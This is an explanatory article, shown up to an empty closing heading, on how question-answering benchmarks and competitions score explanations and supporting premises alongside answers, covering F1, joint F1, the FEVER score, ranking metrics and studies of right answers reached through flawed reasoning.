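# Scoring Explanations as Well as Answers in Question-Answering Benchmarks and Competitions

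## Why score an explanation separately from the answer?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to compare computer systems. A program or a person marks each system's answers, and the share that match the reference answers is the system's answer accuracy, which usually determines its rank. Many benchmarks supply a passage of text with each question to test reading. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, sorted such datasets by where their questions come from. Most dataset makers have people, usually crowd workers, write questions about a passage. Others collect search engine queries, take questions from exams written for humans, or generate questions by algorithm.

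Benchmark makers favour answers that are easy to mark, such as a choice from a list, a stretch of words copied from the passage, or a number. But as Dunietz and colleagues point out, a list of choices gives hints, and copying from the passage rules out questions about anything the passage only implies.

The strictest marking rule is exact match, which gives 1 if the output is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. It fails a system that writes 0.5 where the reference has 1/2, so mathematical benchmarks compare values instead. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark of recent mathematics competitions, extracts the final answer from a marked box and uses algebra software to test whether it equals the reference. A language model then checks the match too, and people review the suspicious cases.

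All of that concerns the final answer. Graders can also mark the supporting premises (the given statements a system cites as grounds for its answer), the reasoning chain (the ordered steps between question and answer), or a free-text explanation. They often mark free-text explanations with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points, and the grader may be a person or a language model (a model grader). A few competitions add a live defence, in which a team presents its system and answers judges' questions about the design. The judges then grade the team's account of its system rather than a single answer from the system.

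### One question, four outcomes

Suppose a university has these regulations:

1. A student who fails a course may resit the examination once.
2. Rule 1 does not apply to a student who was absent from more than a quarter of the seminars.
3. An absence with a medical certificate does not count towards Rule 2.
4. Resits take place within six weeks of the results.

Mara has failed a course for the first time. She missed four of its twelve seminars, two of them with a medical certificate. May she resit the exam? Yes, because only two of the absences count, and two of twelve is a sixth.

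An explanation is sound if every step is true or follows from what came before, and the steps together establish the conclusion. An answer can be right or wrong and its explanation sound or unsound, which gives four combinations.

| Answer | Explanation | What the system writes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Two absences count. Two of twelve is less than a quarter, so Rule 2 does not apply and Rule 1 does. Yes. |
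| Right | Unsound | Four of twelve is less than a quarter, so Rule 2 does not apply and Rule 1 does. Yes. |
| Wrong | Unsound | Four of twelve is more than a quarter, so Rule 2 applies. No. |
| Wrong | Sound | Two absences count. Two of twelve is less than a quarter, so Rule 2 does not apply and Rule 1 does. (Answer field: No.) |

Both "yes" outputs get the same score for answer accuracy, but they are not equally useful. If the system really does treat four as less than a quarter of twelve, it will also wrongly tell a student with four absences and no certificate that they can take a resit.

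When a wrong answer follows a sound explanation, the cause is mostly clerical: a slip in the last line, a program that fails to extract the answer, or a mistake in the reference answers. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A system that reasoned well on one of those questions would have lost the mark.

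Graders can also disagree about whether an explanation is sound. Take the explanation "Mara failed, and Rule 1 gives a student who fails a resit, so yes." It skips Rule 2, the only rule that could have denied her the resit. Graders who look only for false statements would accept it, but those who want a complete argument would not. Studies differ in which standard they use, which matters when comparing their numbers.

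### Sound, plausible, faithful

Soundness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and with faithfulness, which is how far the explanation reflects the process that produced the answer.

An explanation can be sound, convincing or faithful without being the other two. Suppose a system answers "yes" to Mara's question only because most resit questions in its training data had that answer. If it then prints a correct derivation in dense logical notation, the explanation is sound, but it convinces few students and doesn't describe how the system reached its answer. A fluent paragraph about how four absences fall comfortably within the permitted quarter may well convince a hurried reader, though it is neither sound nor faithful. The explanation "most questions like this one have the answer yes" is faithful, but it is not a sound argument and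 would not convince the examinations office.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that one score cannot cover both plausibility and faithfulness. A system's explanation might be convincing and also describe how the system decides. If the same explanation were then attached to a system that decides differently, it would be just as convincing but no longer faithful. A grader who sees only the text can therefore judge soundness and plausibility but not faithfulness, which researchers have to test by intervening on the system or its inputs.

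### The basic measures

For supporting premises, the benchmark's makers mark in advance which statements are correct grounds for each question. These statements are the gold set, which for Mara is Rules 1, 2 and 3. Precision is the share of the cited premises that are in the gold set, and recall is the share of the gold set that the system cites. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), and it is low if either one is low. A system that cites all four rules has a precision of 3/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.86, but its exact match is 0 because Rule 4 is not in the gold set.

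Schuff and colleagues give a real example from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which systems answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support the answer. The question was about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. One model gave the right figure, 900,000 square kilometres. It cited one of the two gold sentences but left out the other, which contains the figure, and added an irrelevant sentence about the size of Ghanzi itself. The cited sentences therefore could not have supported the answer, yet their precision, recall and F1 are all one half, which is arguably generous.

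Organisers who mark both the answer and the explanation have to decide whether to combine the two marks. A joint score is a single number that depends on both marks for the same question. A gate is a rule that gives no credit for one part unless another part is right. With a gate on the answer, the system that reasoned correctly about Mara and then entered "no" gets nothing for its reasoning.

Scoring steps and free text requires graders, and graders disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. It is the share of cases on which they agree minus the share expected by chance, divided by one minus the share expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. The intraclass correlation, which serves a similar purpose for numerical marks, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the pieces of work rather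 than differences between graders or noise.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower a score substantially. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists, and separately a debate between language models, locate the first false step in each solution. Where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time. Picking steps at random would have matched 15.1% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is about 0.43. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, kappa between a model grader and each of three human experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.51 on proofs, which most people would call moderate agreement.

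### How often right answers hide bad reasoning

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) object to marking only the answer because models sometimes get it right by spurious inference, which inflates their scores. They also point out that mathematicians reject a result with a faulty derivation even if the number is correct.

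In early 2025, models' solutions to hard mathematics problems were nearly always flawed. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven evaluators grade by hand five models' solutions to 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The evaluators were former national olympiad medallists or people with doctoral training in fields such as mathematics. They counted a solution as correct only if it dealt with every part of the problem and had no significant error. The share of solutions that passed ranged from 0% to 3.8% across the models.

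Some of the problems ask for a concrete final answer, and on those the models appeared to do far better, with answer accuracy between 30.8% and 63.2%. Mahdavi and colleagues then checked the solutions that came with the right answers. None were fully correct for DeepSeek R1, which had the highest answer accuracy of the five models, or for Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini. The share was 12.5% for o1 and 14.3% for o3-mini. The counts were probably small (o1's two percentages fit one full solution among eight right answers to 26 questions), so the differences between models mean little, but for all five, few or none of the right answers came with a fully correct solution.

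One of their examples shows how a model could reach a correct answer without a full proof. The task is to find all functions *f* on the real numbers with *f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *x f*(*x*) − *y f*(*y*). The model tries *f*(*x*) = *kx*, checks that it works, and stops. The answer is correct, but finding all functions requires a proof that no others work, which the model doesn't give. Models used trial and error like this, and generalised from a few examples, more often on problems with a final answer than on problems without one.

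Those models have since been superseded, and results were already mixed by mid-2025. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds to grade proofs, including proofs behind correct final answers to MathArena problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so the 8% drop is not far above grading noise, but the 30% drop is. I think this is a better argument for separate scores than the near-zero figures from a few months earlier, because the proof scores revealed a large difference between two models with similar answer scores. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar split. The best models from outside Google's Gemini family trailed a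 Gemini model by 6.9 points on short answers and by 42.4 points on advanced proofs, though the two tests used different problems.

The best models can now write complete olympiad proofs. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad under a standard that gives 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacks a proof. Models audited the proofs, and three past medallists reviewed the audits.

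Unsound reasoning behind right answers has become less common but has not disappeared. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the faulty reference answers in a set of 79 Humanity's Last Exam physics questions, then collected one solution to each question from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and error-free reasoning, 24 had a right answer but a false step in the reasoning, and 83 had both a wrong answer and an error in the reasoning. About 16% of the right answers (24 of 154) therefore had a false step behind them, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues had found fault with at least 85%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error. The count of 24 is also somewhat uncertain, because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of those solutions. Broader counts are higher. In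 *Reasoning Jury*, by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), a jury of language models flagged defects in 877 of 1,920 solutions to a 2026 competition, including solutions with right and wrong answers.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models take shortcuts, meaning that they guess, search or enumerate at the step where the problem calls for a derivation. On competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems, a panel of models found shortcuts in 8.2% of the correct solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% from GPT-5.5 and 44.1% from the much older GPT-4.1. On easy textbook problems, only 2.2% of all solutions used a shortcut.

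Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean, and for a model that seldom takes shortcuts, those false alarms could outweigh the misses. A shortcut can also be sound. In one of their cases, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, searched nearby and multiplied until the product matched. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proved the answer correct. The model can fairly be criticised for avoiding the number theory that the problem was meant to test, but not for unsound reasoning.

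Questions that are harder to guess would reduce the need to score explanations. For its FrontierMath benchmark, the research group Epoch AI wants answers that are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, so that a guess made without the mathematical work has less than a 1% chance of being right. This approach can't work for Mara's question because it has only two possible answers, and a random guess would be right half the time.

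Grading the explanation can also go wrong, because a right answer can sway the grader. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer, for instance by deleting an essential step or replacing it with a circular argument. The controls were solutions in which answer and reasoning were both valid or both invalid. Nine language models graded at least 90% of the controls correctly. On the damaged solutions with valid answers, GPT-5 graded 51.6% correctly, and the best of the nine, Claude Fable 5, graded 83.4% correctly. People recruited online caught 74.5% of the damaged solutions in an easier subset, only about six points below their success rate at solving such problems.

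## How is the choice of supporting premises scored?

Supporting premises are the easiest part of an explanation to mark. Once a benchmark's makers have fixed a gold set of premises, a program compares it with the premises the system cited, so no human grader can be swayed by a correct answer. Benchmarks turn this comparison into a score in quite different ways.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a system has to answer "Does the *Heron* carry bicycles?" from six premises:

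1. Every ferry to the island carries bicycles.
2. The crossing takes forty minutes.
3. The *Heron* is a ferry to the island.
4. The *Heron* entered service in 1998.
5. Passengers with bicycles board first.
6. No buses run on the island on Sundays.

The answer is yes, and the gold set is {1, 3}, because those two premises establish the answer together and neither does alone. Write C for the set the system cites, G for the gold set, and |C ∩ G| for the number of premises in both. In these symbols, the basic measures are:

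- Precision = |C ∩ G| / |C|
- Recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|
- F1 = 2 |C ∩ G| / (|C| + |G|)

The last line is the earlier formula for F1, simplified. Four systems that all answer "yes" might score as follows.

| Premises cited | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| all six | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

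Scoring only precision favours systems that cite few premises. The system that cites only Premise 1 gets full marks for precision, although that premise doesn't connect the *Heron* with the island. If recall were the only measure, a system would do best by citing every premise.

Citing every premise lowers F1, by an amount that depends on how many premises are irrelevant. If *g* of *n* premises are in the gold set, a system that cites all *n* gets an F1 of 2*g*/(*n* + *g*). That is 0.50 here, and it was 0.86 for Mara's four rules, three of which were gold. With two gold sentences among forty, it would be below 0.10. So on a benchmark with few irrelevant premises, a decent F1 is weak evidence that a system selected anything.

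F1 also does not measure whether the cited premises together form an argument. A system that cites {1, 5}, the two premises that mention bicycles, gets 0.50, the same as one that cites all six, even though the six contain a proof and {1, 5} does not. Exact match avoids that problem, but it gives a system that cites one harmless extra premise the same score as one that cites premises indiscriminately.

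### Joining the evidence to the answer

HotpotQA, the benchmark with the question about Ghanzi, scores answer and evidence together (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). For each of its roughly 113,000 questions, a crowd worker saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. In one test setting, the system receives those two paragraphs shuffled among eight others, which a search program picked because they share words with the question. In the other, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

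The joint score multiplies before it averages:

- Joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision
- Joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall
- Joint F1 = the harmonic mean of joint precision and joint recall

The program computes answer precision and recall from the words that the system's answer shares with the reference. It computes joint F1 for each question and averages the results over questions.

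One HotpotQA question asks for the former band of a musician who died just before his new band's album came out. The reference answer is "Malfunkshun", and the gold set has five supporting sentences. Suppose a system answers "rock band Malfunkshun" and cites three of those five sentences and nothing else. One of its three answer words is in the reference, so answer precision is 1/3 and answer recall is 1. Evidence precision is 1 and evidence recall is 3/5. Joint precision is therefore 1/3, joint recall is 3/5, and joint F1 is 3/7, or about 0.43.

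If the system had written just "Malfunkshun", its joint F1 would have equalled its evidence F1 of 0.75, and if it had named a different band, its joint F1 would have been 0. So when answers are either entirely right or entirely wrong, joint F1 equals evidence F1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, note that HotpotQA ranks models by this number, and they object to it. It gives half marks to an output like the Ghanzi one, and nothing to a system whose evidence shows clearly why it went wrong, though that could help a user catch the mistake. (They also ran a user study, in which F1 was a poor guide to how useful people found a system.)

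Papers that report "joint F1" do not all compute the same quantity. *Compiled Memory* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions given to language agents, multiplies the answer's F1 by the evidence's F1. For the Malfunkshun case, that gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 instead of 0.43. The product is lower when either the answer or the evidence is too long and the other is too short, and higher when both are too long or both are too short. Scores from the two definitions should not be reported in the same table.

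The same work's first version drew lessons only about how to derive answers. Answer F1 went up, but the choice of supporting sentences got worse. A joint score can catch that decline, which a ranking by answers alone would have missed.

Yang and colleagues' baseline system reached a joint F1 of 41.4% with ten paragraphs and 17.9% when it had to search Wikipedia. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) lists a system from the following year at 60.6% on the development questions, which shows fast early progress. To compare systems with people, Yang and colleagues had at least three more crowd workers answer each of 1,000 questions and mark the evidence. They then scored the original worker against the closest new response. Joint F1 was 82.6%, but joint exact match was only 52.3%. A system as good as a crowd worker would thus fail joint exact match on nearly half the questions, mostly because people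 choose different sentences.

Exact match also falls much more than F1 when a system cites too much evidence. When Schuff and colleagues retrained a HotpotQA system with a term meant to tie its evidence to its answer, evidence recall rose from 85.3% to 93.3% and precision fell from 78.0% to 66.8%. F1 fell by less than four points, while exact match fell from 39.8% to 26.0%.

The data also contains a shortcut. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that 70.4% of the training questions have exactly two gold sentences, and that 60.0% of all gold sentences are the first in their paragraph. If the 60% holds for the two-sentence questions, a system that found the right two paragraphs and always cited the first sentence of each would have an evidence F1 of about 0.6 on those questions. The 2018 baseline got 0.67 overall, though it also had to find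 the paragraphs.

### Allowing more than one right set

If the ferry example had a seventh premise, "The *Heron* carries bicycles," a system that cited only Premise 7 would have a complete argument, but its F1 against {1, 3} would be 0. Any metric with a single gold set has this problem.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a fact-checking benchmark, records several gold sets of evidence for a claim. Its 185,445 claims are altered sentences from Wikipedia. A system labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and for the first two labels it must cite sentences as evidence. Each gold set supports or refutes the claim in full and contains nothing superfluous.

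A claim earns 1 point if the label is right and the cited sentences include every member of at least one gold set, and 0 otherwise. Claims that lack enough information need only the right label. The FEVER score is the average over all claims.

If the gold sets are {1, 3} and {7}, citing {1, 3}, {1, 3, 5} or {7} would earn the point, but citing {1} would not. The rule doesn't penalize extra sentences, but systems can't cite everything because a cited set may contain at most five sentences, according to *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018). That limit would barely restrict a system choosing from six premises, but it greatly restricts one choosing from some 25 million sentences.

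Requiring correct evidence lowered scores considerably at first. The best system in the original FEVER paper labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, but only 31.9% when correct evidence was also required. UNC-NLP then won a 23-team contest with a FEVER score of 64.2% (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*). Three of the top four results show that precision has little effect on the score.

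| Team | Evidence precision (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Label accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP (1st) | 42.3 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group (2nd) | 22.2 | 82.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| Papelo (4th) | 92.2 | 50.0 | 61.1 | 57.4 |

Almost four in five of the sentences the second-placed team cited were outside the gold sets. Papelo had the highest evidence F1 in the contest but came fourth, partly because its labels were less accurate.

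Claims without enough information are exempt from the evidence requirement, and the organisers divided the test claims equally among the three labels. A system that answers "not enough information" every time therefore scores 33.3% without citing any sentences. Eight of the 23 teams scored less than that.

The annotators missed valid evidence, even with several gold sets per claim. After the contest, volunteers checked sentences that the systems had cited for 618 claims. They found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled as supported or refuted, and evidence for 87 claims labelled as having too little. Thorne and colleagues drew these claims from the ones that systems had got wrong, so the rate of missing evidence is surely lower across the whole test set. Still, a system that cited only one of those 308 sets would have received no credit for correct work.

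### Ranking a store of facts

The 2019 and 2020 shared tasks at TextGraphs, a workshop on graph methods for language processing, tested explanation separately from answering. Each system received an elementary science question with its correct answer and had to rank a store of facts so that those in the gold explanation came first. *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (Chia, Witteveen and Andrews, 2019) reports that the store in the 2019 task held about 5,000 facts and that each explanation used between 1 and 16 of them.

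The metric is mean average precision. For one question, go down the ranking, and at each gold fact note the share of facts so far that are gold. The average of those shares is the average precision:

- Average precision = (1 / |G|) × the sum, over the gold facts, of precision at that fact's rank

If a system ranks the ferry premises 1, 5, 3 and then the rest, the gold premises are at ranks 1 and 3. Precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so the average is 0.83. The order 5, 1, 3 gives (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.58. If the two gold premises are ranked last, the average is 0.27. The system's score is the mean of these averages over all questions.

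Every system is expected to rank the whole store, so citing everything is no advantage here, but a system also never has to decide where the explanation ends. A system that ranks Premises 1 and 3 at the top gets full marks without showing that it could tell those two were enough.

Chia and colleagues took third place in 2019 with a score of 0.402. After the contest they refined a standard keyword-matching method, which compares texts by their shared words and gives rare words more weight. It scored 0.427, which would have placed second. Using BERT, a language model from 2018, to re-rank the top 64 facts raised the score to 0.477. A method can evidently score well on this task by matching words, without any inference.

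An average can also hide a trade between kinds of fact. The gold facts have roles, such as "central" for the core science and "grounding" for facts that link the core to the particular question. On the development questions, BERT re-ranking raised the score on central facts from 0.50 to 0.56 and lowered it on grounding facts from 0.14 to 0.09. The overall score went up slightly, from 0.497 to 0.509. (The gap between the roles themselves means less, because central facts near the top of a ranking push grounding facts down.)

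The way the scoring program handled missing facts mattered more than any of these methods. Chia and colleagues found that it gave 0 to every ranking that left out even one gold fact. When they changed it to treat missing facts as ranked extremely low, the score of one of the organisers' baselines, which returned only ten facts per question, rose from 0.054 to 0.214. For 2021 the organisers replaced the yes-or-no gold sets with graded relevance ratings.

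### Discounting for believable content

Task 11 of the 2026 edition of SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks on language, is about syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Its premise subtasks score the answer, the evidence, and whether the truth of the conclusion sways the system. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, so a system swayed by its truth will wrongly call the argument valid.

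Subtask 2 (in English) and Subtask 4 (in twelve languages) add irrelevant premises. The system has to judge whether the argument is valid and pick out the relevant premises, which the organisers define as those necessary and sufficient to entail the conclusion. An invalid argument has none, so its gold set is empty. F1 is undefined when the gold set and the cited set are both empty, so a scoring program has to skip such cases or count them as 1. How it handles them matters because half of the 960 training syllogisms described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) are invalid.

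*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical mistake. The relevant premises were that no circles are three-sided figures and that all triangles are three-sided figures. A model picked the first but replaced the second with "Some isosceles triangles are three-sided figures", which has similar wording but is too weak to support the conclusion. The model's F1 on that item is 0.5.

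To measure how far believability sways the verdicts, the organisers divide the syllogisms into four groups: valid and plausible (VP), valid and implausible (VI), invalid and plausible (IP), and invalid and implausible (II). With A for the accuracy in each group, in percent, the content effect is the average of four gaps:

- Content effect = (|A(VP) − A(IP)| + |A(VI) − A(II)| + |A(VP) − A(VI)| + |A(IP) − A(II)|) / 4

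The combined score for the premise subtasks is then:

- Score = ½ (accuracy + premise F1) / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The task's website loosely describes this as a ratio to the content effect, which would mean dividing by zero for an unbiased system. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, specify the numerator, and Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the logarithmic discount. The published results fit these two parts combined. For example, Muhamad and colleagues' accuracy of 98.94, F1 of 95.43 and content effect of 2.0 on Subtask 2 give 97.19 / 2.10, or 46.3, their leaderboard score.

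These are the leading results that Muhamad and colleagues list:

| Subtask | Team | Accuracy | Premise F1 | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (English) | Habib_TAZ | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | YNU-NLP | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | PA | 100 | 98.95 | 0 | 99.47 |
| 2 | junhaofu | 96.84 | 94.21 | 1.13 | 54.43 |
| 4 (twelve languages) | PA | 100 | 94.36 | 0 | 97.18 |
| 4 | YNU-NLP | 90.10 | 89.58 | 1.26 | 49.51 |
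| 4 | sungbin_kai | 86.46 | 86.80 | 1.20 | 48.48 |
| 4 | ufal_cuni | 84.90 | 83.42 | 1.37 | 45.20 |
| 4 | ITLC | 91.15 | 98.31 | 2.19 | 43.83 |

Habib_TAZ, the team of Shaikh and colleagues, got its perfect score by training a comparatively small language model on syllogisms that a program generated from all 256 possible forms. One part of the network outputs the verdict and another rates each premise, so the premises it selects may not be the ones that led to the verdict. The same team came sixth on Subtask 4 with 37.78. Kartáč and colleagues chose premises by applying the organisers' definition almost literally. They translated the argument into formal logic, removed one premise at a time, and kept only those a theorem prover needed to reach the conclusion. On their validation data, this gave an F1 of 87.8%, compared with 72.7% when a small language model picked the premises from the same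 formulas.

The premise score has little influence on the ranking. ITLC, Muhamad and colleagues' team, had the best F1 of the top five on Subtask 4 and the second-best accuracy, but came fifth. On Subtask 2, the team compared asking a language model directly, which gave an average of accuracy and F1 of 97.4 and a combined score of 34.9, with their parsing method, which gave 97.2 and 46.3. The eleven-point gap in combined score came entirely from the content effect.

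That would be reasonable if the test set were large enough to measure the content effect reliably, but it is not. Subtask 2 had 190 test items, or roughly 48 per group. One wrong verdict lowers its group's accuracy by about two points, which produces a content effect of about 1. In an ablation by Shaikh and colleagues, a version with one wrong verdict (99.47% accuracy) and a premise F1 of 98.95 scored 57.5. PA had the same F1 and no wrong verdicts, and scored 99.5.

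Kartáč and colleagues calculated the content effect to expect from an unbiased system. If the system is right with probability *a* in every group of *N* items, chance alone produces a content effect of about 200 √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*)). At 98% accuracy and 48 items per group, that is 2.3, enough to cut the score by more than half. On Subtask 1, which has no premise selection, only four submissions had a content effect that chance could not readily explain. A larger test would only partly help, because even with 1,000 items a single flipped verdict lowers an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points. When Kartáč and colleagues resampled the test items for their own Subtask 2 entry, the 95% interval for its combined score ran from 29 to 58, which includes the scores of fourth through sixth place.

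## Does a higher premise score mean a better explanation?

A premise score compares a system's citation with a gold set, so it is only as good as that set. Suppose a benchmark asks whether Lena may graduate and gives four premises:

1. A student with 180 credits may graduate.
2. A student whose thesis has passed may graduate.
3. Lena has 180 credits.
4. Lena's thesis has passed.

Premises 1 and 3 prove that she may, and so do Premises 2 and 4. If the benchmark's makers marked only {1, 3} as gold, the scores come out like this:

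| Premises cited | Do they prove it? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| all four | Yes | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

A valid proof that the annotators didn't mark scores 0, while a pair of premises that proves nothing scores 0.5. If a system finds both proofs but can't tell which one the annotators marked, it does best on average by citing the premises of both, which guarantees a score of 0.67. Picking one proof at random scores either 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5.

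### Listing every correct set

If someone translates the premises into formal logic, a theorem prover can find all the correct sets. A set is sufficient if the conclusion follows from it. The prover tests this by adding the conclusion's negation to the set and looking for a contradiction. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any premise makes it insufficient.

The method that Kartáč and colleagues used at SemEval, removing one premise at a time and keeping only those the proof needs, finds one minimal set. Which one it finds depends on the order. Starting from Premise 1, the method drops 1, keeps 2, drops 3 and keeps 4, which leaves {2, 4}. Working backwards from Premise 4, it leaves {1, 3}. (SemEval's definition of relevant premises, as those necessary and sufficient for the conclusion, breaks down here, because no single premise is necessary.)

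No minimal set can contain another, so once the prover has found {2, 4}, any other minimal set must lack Premise 2 or Premise 4. Deleting either premise and running the method again on the rest gives {1, 3}. A third minimal set would have to lack at least one premise from each pair, and no such set proves the conclusion, so {2, 4} and {1, 3} are the only minimal sets.

A scoring program could then compare a citation with every minimal set and keep the best F1, which would give {2, 4} full marks. Citing {1, 4} would still earn 0.50, so a stricter program might drop F1 and use the prover to check whether the cited premises suffice and whether any is redundant.

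This works for logic puzzles and tidy regulations, but the number of minimal sets can become very large. An argument with ten steps and two interchangeable premises for each step has 1,024 of them. If two premises contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the prover will list that pair as a proof of every conclusion. The biggest obstacle is that ordinary text leaves a lot unsaid. If Premise 3 said that Lena had "finished her coursework", a reader would probably accept the argument, but a prover would reject it until someone added a premise linking finished coursework to 180 credits.

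### Rating facts one by one

Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, measured how much a single gold set misses when explanations are written in ordinary language. They used the elementary science questions behind the TextGraphs shared tasks, whose gold explanations average six facts. One question asks what will most likely occur when trees are cleared from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation is that plant roots inhibit erosion and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model instead cited the facts that tree roots decrease erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. Its explanation was good but would have scored 0 because it shared no facts with the gold one.

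Science teachers then rated about 29 candidate facts for each of some 4,400 questions from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core), with two teachers rating each fact. The teachers found 80,600 relevant facts outside the gold explanations, about four times as many as the explanations contained, and rated 43,600 of them important or core. They often disagreed about the exact rating (kappa was 0.46), but mostly by a single point.

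Jansen and colleagues also checked whole explanations from three models on 50 questions. The program counted an explanation as complete if it contained every gold fact that the teachers had rated important or core. The human judge asked whether the facts led from question to answer without a significant gap.

| Model | Complete according to the program (%) | Complete according to the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
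| Text generator (T5) | 10 | 44 |
| Hand-built schemas | 21 | 44 |
| Ranker (TFR-BERT) | 36 | 72 |

The program missed at least half of the complete explanations for every model. It also scored the schemas well above the text generator, although the judge rated the two equal. One of the paper's authors made the first judgements, but a teacher agreed with 89% of them, and the gaps between the program's results and the judge's are too large for differences between human judges to explain.

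Some benchmarks collect several gold explanations instead. Jansen and colleagues describe R4C, for which crowd workers wrote three explanations per question and a program scores a system's explanation against the closest one. They doubt that this can work for explanations longer than two or three facts, because there are too many combinations.

The 2021 TextGraphs task used the teachers' ratings. Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues (2021), in *TextGraphs 2021 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*, count about 250,000 of them, which fits two ratings for each of 126,000 facts. The task's scale ran from 0 to 6, presumably the two ratings added together. The organisers also replaced mean average precision, which needs yes-or-no labels, with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In its usual form:

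- DCG = the sum, over ranks *i*, of (rating of the fact at rank *i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)
- NDCG = DCG of the system's ranking / DCG of the best possible ranking

If three facts have ratings of 6, 4 and 0, the best order has a DCG of 6 + 4/1.58, or 8.52. A system that swaps the first two gets 4 + 6/1.58, or 7.79, for an NDCG of 0.91. The winning team scored 0.820, compared with 0.501 for a baseline that matched words, but the team scored just 0.467 on facts that shared no words with the question or answer.

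The new score was fairer to facts that the original annotators had overlooked, but it no longer measured whether the facts formed an argument. During the contest, a competitor, mdda (2021), pointed out in the task's forum thread *Evaluation Criteria* that teams could now do well by guessing the rating of each fact separately. Jansen, one of the organisers, replied that nobody had yet worked out how to measure both relevance and completeness for explanations this long. He hoped that a system good at finding relevant facts would probably have everything it needed for a complete explanation.

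The results support the objection. Kalyan, Witteveen and Andrews (2021), in *Textgraphs-15 Shared Task System Description*, took second place with language models that rated each fact against the question and answer, independently of the other facts in the explanation. They questioned how much the new ratings helped with the problem of reasoning over several facts. The ratings also don't penalize repetition. For a question about why the Sun appears to cross the sky, four facts have the top rating of 6, and two of those are nearly the same statement about the Earth's rotation. A ranking that puts both near the top gets full credit for each.

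### Does the citation fit the system's own answer?

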